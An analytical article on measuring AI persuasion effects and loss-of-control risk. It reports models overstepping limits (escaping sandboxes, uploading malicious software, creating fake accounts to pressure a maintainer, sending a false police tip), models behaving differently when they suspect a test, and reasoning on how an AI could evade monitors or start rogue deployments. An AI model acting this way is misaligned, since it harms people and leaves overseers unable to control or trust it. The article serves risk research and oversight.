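*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides values for the first three. In one experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents by about 13 points. Five weeks later, support was still about 5 points higher, so about 38% of the effect persisted. The researchers also advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

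For counter-persuasion, one can borrow a result from DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026). They found that ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive when people had first read a short warning that it was biased against their party. In a country with 10 million voters, the net change is then

13 × 0.009 × 0.38 × 0.72 ≈ 0.032 percentage points

or about 3,200 people. Other plausible values give very different answers:

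| Case | E | R | P | C | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 13 | 0.9% | 38% | 28% | 3,200 |
| Weaker effect outside the experiment | 1.8 | 0.9% | 38% | 28% | 450 |
| Vote up to ten months later | 13 | 0.9% | 14% | 28% | 1,200 |
| One voter in ten has the conversation | 13 | 10% | 38% | 28% | 36,000 |
| Rival campaign cancels the effect | 13 | 0.9% | 38% | 100% | 0 |
| Covert argument by a popular chatbot | 1 | 25% | 100% | 0% | 25,000 |

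The second row uses a survey of 12 experts, whose median estimate was that video advertisements keep 14% of their experimental effect in the real world. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The third row uses the share of the AI's effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found in their follow-up. The last row uses the 1-point covert effect. It assumes that half of voters use the chatbot, that half of those users disagree with the position it promotes, and that the vote takes place at the end of the eight weeks.

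A covert effect that is tiny for each user could therefore persuade about eight times as many people as the advertised chatbot. Reach also has much more room to grow than persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le found that newer models moved opinion on the same immigration policy by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Raising *E* from 13 to 20 lifts the starting result to only about 4,900 people, while *R* could in principle rise a hundredfold.

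The discount assumed for real-world conditions can reverse a conclusion. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect, while the advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest expert estimate. At the median estimate of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

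Counter-persuasion is just as uncertain. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had argued for a conspiracy theory. That would put *C* near 100% for people who receive a correction, but many people would not receive one.

The formula also covers only opinions, not behaviour. The 2025 framework counts each newly persuaded person as a vote, although its experiment asked about college fees, not candidates. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues studied petitions and donations as well as attitudes, and found that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. Adding a factor for behaviour to the formula would therefore require separate evidence.

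### Looking for the effect in an election

A growing number of campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 US midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign that AI persuasion worked. One campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

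This counts against a very large effect, but election results are too noisy to reveal a small one. Even the largest shift in the table, 36,000 people, is less than 0.4 points, about a tenth of that polling error. Most of the money also went to advertisements, which are not interactive, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of conversations.

### No unit for the harm

Even an exact count of persuaded people would not measure harm. Doctors, charities and candidates all persuade people, and some of the 3,200 people in the example might end up better informed. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A survey of opinions before and after a conversation cannot separate the two.

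There is also no agreed unit for damage to trust or public reasoning. Pollsters can measure a five-point fall in trust in news, but nobody can say how that compares with a $1 billion fraud. The baseline is disputed too, because much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI should be judged by whether it does better or worse than the persuasion it replaces. Some of the harm may build up slowly in institutions, without any single event to count.

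Attribution is difficult even in elections, where votes can be counted. Suppose a candidate wins by 2,000 votes after an AI campaign gained them 3,200. The campaign changed the result, but so did everything else worth more than 2,000 votes to the candidate, perhaps including a television debate or the weather. If the margin had been 50,000, the same campaign would not have changed the result. An analyst estimating the probability that AI changes a result must therefore also forecast how close the election will be.

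### Two responses to the same gap

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess harmful manipulation, but they may do so in words, without measuring the harm. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's tests at the time rated its o1 model mainly by how persuasive people thought its messages were, which is rarely a good guide to whether messages change minds.

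OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, removed persuasion from the tracked categories, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. Under this version, a tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of a model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
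- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in that form, or at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, and in the same sentence it referred to its definition of severe harm. It did not say that persuasion failed the "measurable" test. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse.

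Persuasion would have only partly met the "measurable" criterion anyway. Researchers can measure the capability well, but the gap between 21 points and 1 point in Velez and colleagues' study suggests that high scores do not closely track real influence. The severity criterion excludes even more, because damage to an election counts only through the resulting deaths or economic losses.

The same framework also created a middle option, "research categories," for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, including some that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into these categories, but not persuasion.

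### Whether to leave out what cannot be measured

There is a good argument for leaving persuasion out of a framework like OpenAI's. Nobody knows how much harm a 14-point effect in a survey corresponds to, so any capability threshold for persuasion would be arbitrary, and a company could set it wherever its next model would pass. Defending that threshold would also take time away from work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, where tests measure something closer to the harm.

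The case against excluding persuasion from the framework is that a risk outside it cannot delay a release, however persuasive the model becomes. Leaving out risks because they are hard to measure also gives a company less reason to measure them better. And the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy suits persuasion poorly, because people whose minds an AI has changed may not think there is anything to remedy.

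The first argument justifies declining to put a probability on damage to democracy, but not ignoring the parts that companies can measure. Reach greatly affects the calculation, and an AI company can estimate from its own records how many people discuss politics with its chatbot. It can also test the chatbot's accuracy. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Companies could also commit that their models will never argue covertly for a political position. Auditors could check this without estimating the damage to public debate, by having test users raise political topics in thousands of ordinary conversations and comparing the answers.

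## Loss of control: what can be measured now

Loss of control has never happened, so it has no base rate. Researchers can still measure things that might lead to it. They can test which tasks AI agents can complete, count how often agents break rules in tests, and investigate cases where agents exceeded their authority on real systems. None of these measurements gives the probability of catastrophe, which some specialists estimate by other means.

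### Rates and their denominators

Researchers can run an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and record whether it reaches outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results for three Anthropic models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop from 39% is far too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size. The gap between the other two models means little, since it amounts to two cases in 1,000 scenarios.

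Some tests have affected real people by accident. Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

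The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a similar problem in July 2026, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

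The apparent rate of such behaviour depends heavily on which transcripts are used as the denominator. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which comprised six runs, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the models might have reached the internet. After finding a fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

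| Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions that affected real people | 43 UK AISI runs with internet access | about one in 5 |
| 6 runs that attacked real systems | 141,000 hacking tests with possible internet access | about one in 23,500 |
| 7 runs that attacked real systems | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | about one in 69 million |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The last is so low partly because most of those transcripts contained no opportunity to attack anything. Only 9.2 million of them showed enough sign of internet access to warrant a closer look. The first is high partly because it counts a broader range of actions. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%, because it is based on only 43 runs.

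The counts can also be incomplete. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first scan had missed a set of transcripts. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds for the same reason.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases from tests and from the company's own use of Claude. They fall into four groups:

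- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. Fortune reported in October 2026 that in one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

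To turn these cases into a rate, an analyst would need to know how often Claude used real websites and what share of its unintended actions anyone noticed. Later counts will also be harder to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That is a sensible precaution, but it means the evaluations could produce fewer such cases next year even if the models are no more careful.

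### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combines evidence of this kind into a single judgement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

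METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if their progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from companies' published reports, companies' private disclosures, and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and on deceptiveness, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

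On opportunity, it found that companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the monitoring varied in quality and a skilled human could get around some of it.

METR concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, for example, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

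"Plausibly" has no agreed numerical meaning, but the rest of METR's conclusion is easier to test because it specifies what the agents could not do. Evidence that a large rogue deployment had survived a company's investigation in March 2026 would show that the conclusion was wrong.

The four companies had some influence over the evidence. Any of them could have left the project without the public finding out, and they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

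### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also gives its conclusions in words, rating the risk of sabotage by the company's models as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that an AI with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research.

Anthropic does not define "very low", but it describes two extremes. Serious sabotage would be very unlikely if AI could not reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything. It would be highly plausible if AI did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. A footnote quantifies the size of the harm, not the likelihood of sabotage. Anthropic concentrates on sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, such as from 1%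 to 1.5% or from 0.001% to 0.0015%.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report, and agreed with the rating, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. By the 3/*n* rule, six weeks without a major incident rule out only rates above about one every two weeks. An early version of the same model had also been involved in one of the four hacking incidents, in January. Nobody knew about that incident until August, but it happened in a test, so METR was right about public use.

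In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The reasoning behind the new rating looks more like a calculation than February's did. As Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it, Anthropic divided misalignment into known and unknown kinds, and for each kind considered

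risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

But Anthropic rated these factors in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". If "low" means 10%, multiplying two "low" factors gives 1%, and if it means 1%, the product is 0.01%.

Many of the factors also depend on the same assumption, that current models are bad at misbehaving covertly. Anthropic accepts that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. The claim that hidden misalignment is unlikely and the claim that the company would catch it both depend on this assumption, so an error in it would be a common cause of failure, like a bad batch of fuel that stops both of a reactor's generators.

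According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The change may therefore reflect the strength of the company's knowledge more than the likelihood of harm. Flage and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately. Mowshowitz, who would lean towards "medium", notes that none of these words has a strict definition.

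The rating also does not follow the test results closely. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic rated the same kind of risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low" in November, although that model had reached outside its sandbox less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5. This may be justified, since a more capable model could do more damage when it misbehaves. Without numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the company gave to the frequency of misbehavior and how much to the potential damage.

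### Tests chosen to provoke

Researchers often design tests to bring out bad behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, for example, put AI agents into high-stakes simulations and describe cases in which the agents covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible. To find out how common it is in ordinary use, one also has to know how often the situation arises:

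rate in use = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₃ + …

Here each *f* is the share of real tasks that present a given kind of situation, and each *r* is the rate of bad behaviour in it. Tests measure *r*. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic built an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. At Mythos 5's rate, situations like this would add about 0.8 severely harmful actions per million real tasks if they came up in one task in a million, and about 80 if they came up in one in 10,000.

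Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is a reason to think *f* is small, but it doesn't give a value. The sum also includes situations nobody has thought to test. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't predict the incidents because the company had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Tests can therefore exaggerate the behaviours they target and still miss the one that matters. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations and on benchmarks of how inclined models are to misbehave.

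### Models that suspect a test

If an AI recognises a test and acts differently, the test is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether an AI behaves as intended.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of scenarios in the sandbox test, where it misbehaved in 3.1% overall. Its misbehavior rate in the 4% of scenarios where it suspected nothing could then be anywhere from zero to 78%. It would be zero if the model misbehaved only when it suspected a test, and 78% if it misbehaved only when it did not.

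It is unclear whether models behave better or worse when they suspect they are being tested. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test of cheating. In the replication of the hacking incidents, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

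What a model writes about its situation is also an unreliable record of what it has recognised. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation. In July Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had believed it, but by September the company had changed its mind. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

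*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the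 behaviour better or worse. An analyst needs that estimate to correct the rates measured in tests.

### From overreach to catastrophe

Even with a perfect count of how often agents exceed their authority, estimating the risk of losing control would require knowing what fraction of those events lead to it. Suppose agents around the world seriously overstep 10,000 times a year. If one event in 100,000 led to loss of control, it would happen about once every ten years, and if one in ten billion did, about once in a million years. Nobody knows the fraction, and the incidents so far barely narrow it down. Seven attacks on real systems without a catastrophe are compatible with a chance as high as 35% per attack. Almost everyone would put the chance far lower, but they would be relying on their understanding of how such attacks work.

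Specialists disagree about whether recklessness in AI agents would lead to loss of control. In the four hacking incidents, each agent worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. This kind of recklessness may never develop into loss of control, however common it becomes. But it might lead there quite directly if a much more capable agent pursued a task with the same disregard for limits.

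The ratio may change as well. Mowshowitz argues that a capable enough model would not try a harmful plan until it had a good chance of working. Failed attempts could then become rarer while the danger grew. Training could have a similar effect if it removed only the misbehaviour that people notice. A falling count of incidents could mean that models have become more careful, which would be good news, or that they have become better at waiting until they are likely to succeed.

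### A score that predicts simulated failures

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested whether simple measurements can at least predict worse behaviour in more elaborate simulations. Their study, from November, scores each AI model on three factors that resemble METR's questions:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

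The three factors cover 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, autonomy and deception, which the researchers measured with 29 sets of tasks. They multiplied the factors because they consider the risk high only when all three are present.

They then built 20 scenarios with 20 cases each and ran 13 models through all 400 cases. A case counted as a failure if the model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Across individual pairs of a model and a scenario, it was 0.57.

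A correlation of 0.57 means that the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Part of the remaining variation is noise, because a model with a true failure rate of 50% could easily fail 6 or 14 times in 20 cases. The correlation of 0.84 is stronger, but it comes from only 13 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95.

The result supports using quick tests to identify the models likely to do worse in resource-intensive simulations, and which weakness to work on first. Capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, for example, although the two had similar capabilities.

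It does not validate the score as a measure of real loss of control. The researchers built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, so the simulations draw on the same 13 aspects as the score. Both would miss a loss of control that arose from anything else. The simulations also share the problems of other tests, because their designers chose the situations and the models may have recognised them as tests.

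A correlation also does not show how high the risk is. If every model had failed a tenth as often, the correlation would have been the same. A model that scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on the three factors gets an overall score of 0.06, but that is not a 6% chance of escaping control. Converting the score to a probability would require knowing how often models with similar scores had escaped control in the real world, and no such model has.

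## Loss of control: attempts at an overall probability

There are no past cases of losing control of AI to count, so people estimate its overall probability either by reasoning through the steps that would lead to it or by asking specialists. The estimates range from well under one in a million to more than three in four.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help them. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

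| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
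| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable". It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he assigned low or high probabilities to the premises. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

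In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but his note on the change gives no new values for the premises. Setting the first premise to 100% would raise the product only to about 8%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the others too. Anyone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first premise nearly certain, but keeps his other original estimates, would also get about 8%.

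### Objections to the chain

Splitting an argument into many premises can push the overall probability down. Someone who hesitates to give any premise more than 90% cannot get a total above about 53% from six premises, or 35% from ten, however strong the case for each. Carlsmith accepts this, but replies that a short argument can push the probability up by hiding how many things have to go wrong. He also points out that a bias in one method does not make another method better. He rewrote his argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent.

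People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments and companies are equally likely to handle dangerous AI well or badly. Premises 4 and 5 each have a 10% chance if they handle it well and a 90% chance if they handle it badly. Each premise seems to have a 50% chance, so the product is 25%. But if AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage (premise 4), people are probably handling it badly, and the chance of premise 5 is 82%. The correct product is 41%. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger and offers the shorter version partly as a remedy.

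Some evidence suggests that multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives a lower answer than judging the argument as a whole. In 2023, a group of superforecasters judged the same six premises. Their median values multiply to about 0.2%, but their median probability for the whole argument was 1%. Faulty conditional reasoning may explain only part of this gap, because multiplying medians can itself distort a panel's view.

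The third objection is that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith agrees. He treats his product as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He considers the omission small because he would be much less worried if he learned that a premise was false.

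He also thinks the risk may be lower, because very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses the risk with are already worried about it.

### What panels and forecasters estimate

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own overall probabilities, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median was about 3%, but hardly any of the reviewers gave a figure close to that.

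*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Those who rated misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that people did not intend, gave it on average a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. Their average estimate without those efforts was about 17%.

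The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) was far less worried about the near future. The institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It also asked how the answer would change if AI progress up to 2030 were slow or rapid. In September, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) added estimates of a similar outcome from four leading AI models:

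| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Much of the gap between 17% and 0.3% comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted events that cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the institute's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance of the larger catastrophe.

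Neither survey measures loss of control exactly. The institute's definition would exclude a takeover that left most people alive but might include a war fought with AI weapons under human command.

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is a good reason to take the models seriously on questions that can later be scored, but a much weaker reason to trust them on a catastrophe in 2100. The models have also probably learned from the same arguments and surveys as the human experts.

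Medians also hide disagreement that discussion may not resolve. In an earlier project, 22 people with opposing views of AI risk worked together on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Wording also affects estimates, at least among non-specialists. In one survey, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the question was phrased differently.

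### A narrow interval from independent draws

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses an engineering method based on a bowtie diagram, which has the unwanted event in the middle, threats that could cause it on the left, and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right are meant to limit the harm.

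The model has six threats: runaway self-improvement, power-seeking, deception, goals that people can no longer correct, disabled off-switches, and malicious misuse. For each threat, the researchers multiply its probability by the chance that every barrier against it fails. For deception, the central values are

20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%

The last three numbers are the chances that training an AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and aligning its goals would each fail. Adding up all six threats gives 12.4%. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

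That interval is narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so the errors mostly cancel. But someone who underestimates how capable AI will become is likely to underestimate several of the threats and overestimate most of the barriers.

The researchers' sensitivity test shows part of the effect. Setting all six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges gives 8.2%, and setting them to the top gives 17.9%. These results are extremes rather than a 90% interval, but the test leaves all the barriers unchanged. If every threat and barrier value rose and fell together, the published ranges would imply a 90% interval from about 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide as the reported one.

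The barriers could also fail together, which would raise the central estimate as well as widen the interval. A system deceptive enough to get past the strongest barrier might get past the others too. The chance that all three barriers against deception fail would then be 45% instead of 13.5%. If the same were true of every threat, the overall probability would be about 38%.

| Assumption | Probability of losing control by 2070 |
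|---|---|
| All inputs vary independently, as published | 12.8% (90% interval 11.3% to 14.4%) |
| All six threats at the bottom or top of their ranges | 8.2% or 17.9% |
| All inputs rise and fall together | 90% interval 6.4% to 23.5% |
| Central values, but barriers fail together | about 38% |

Most of the inputs are opinions from the literature. The researchers derive the 15% for runaway self-improvement partly from Carlsmith's 65% for his first premise and from surveys of AI experts. They base the 60% failure rate for sandboxes partly on role-playing games in which one person tries to talk a human guard into releasing an imaginary AI. They note that they inferred many of the other values, which no source states. They say their result agrees with expert estimates, but this does little to confirm it because expert estimates were among the inputs.

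About a fifth of the 12.4% comes from people misusing an AI that does what they want, which most definitions would not count as loss of control. The severity figure is also misleading. The researchers report an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and conclude that safeguards would usually limit the harm, but their formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that step, their values add up to about 14, above the top of the scale, because the model adds the scores of six consequences that could occur together.

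### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Tests could improve the evidence for some parts of such a model. A company can measure how often an agent escapes from a sandbox, what share of sabotage attempts a monitor catches, and how quickly staff can stop an agent. If tests showed that sandboxes fail 5% of the time instead of 60%, the bowtie's total would fall from 12.4% to 11%. But the forecast runs to 2070, and nobody can yet test the systems of 2050. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, cannot be tested.

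Nuclear engineers also have some data on which failures happen together, because plants have recorded several generators failing at once. AI companies have no comparable record of all their safeguards failing together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen. The same internal policies may set an agent's permissions, the rules for reviewing its code and the threshold for raising an alarm. If staff relax all of these under pressure to work faster, several safeguards that seem separate weaken at once.

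The main difference is that an AI may respond to its safeguards. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, does not try to spread or to avoid the clean-up. Suppose an AI could hide sabotage in 100 ways and a monitor catches 99 of them. If the AI picks at random, the monitor fails 1% of the time, but if the AI can work out which way escapes notice, the monitor fails every time. The monitor's failure rate therefore depends on what the AI knows and wants, so engineers cannot measure it once and put it in a fault tree as they can with a pump's.

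Finally, specialists do not agree on which events belong in the tree. Carlsmith's route to catastrophe requires systems that seek power. In the bowtie, people can also cause a loss of control by misusing AI. Carlucci and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control through ordinary work, without any AI intending it. They add that some researchers use "loss of control" only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. Without an agreed mechanism, better measurements will not necessarily bring the estimates closer together. For example, the sandbox test that lowers the bowtie's total has no obvious place in Carlsmith's chain.

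### Mapping causes without probabilities

SaferAI, which built the nine cyberattack models, says it is taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control. One of its researchers co-wrote the paper by Carlucci and colleagues, which explains why the cyberattack method does not carry over. There is no established way to split loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are too immature to supply the missing values. The paper also sets aside fault trees and bowties, which trace accidents to failed parts and a clear trigger, because a gradual loss of control may have neither.

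The paper's main alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what, which commands each controller can give, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how giving it wrongly, too late or not at all could cause harm, and what might lead to each of these errors.

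Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a typical AI company that lets a coding agent change the company's software. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the agent can do. The safety team can shut the agent down, but may act too late to prevent damage because the warning arrived late or the team had to wait for approval. This can happen even if everyone follows the rules and every component works. The company can fix the problem by speeding up warnings or approvals, without knowing how likely an accident is.

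With a related method, they compared companies' public statements and laws on who controls AI inside a company. They found a named role with authority to expand an AI's use, but none with authority to restrict it. A third method is to look for danger in routine work. For example, a new model may arrive overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old one, or reviewers may gradually come to use an agent's own code as the standard for judging its later work.

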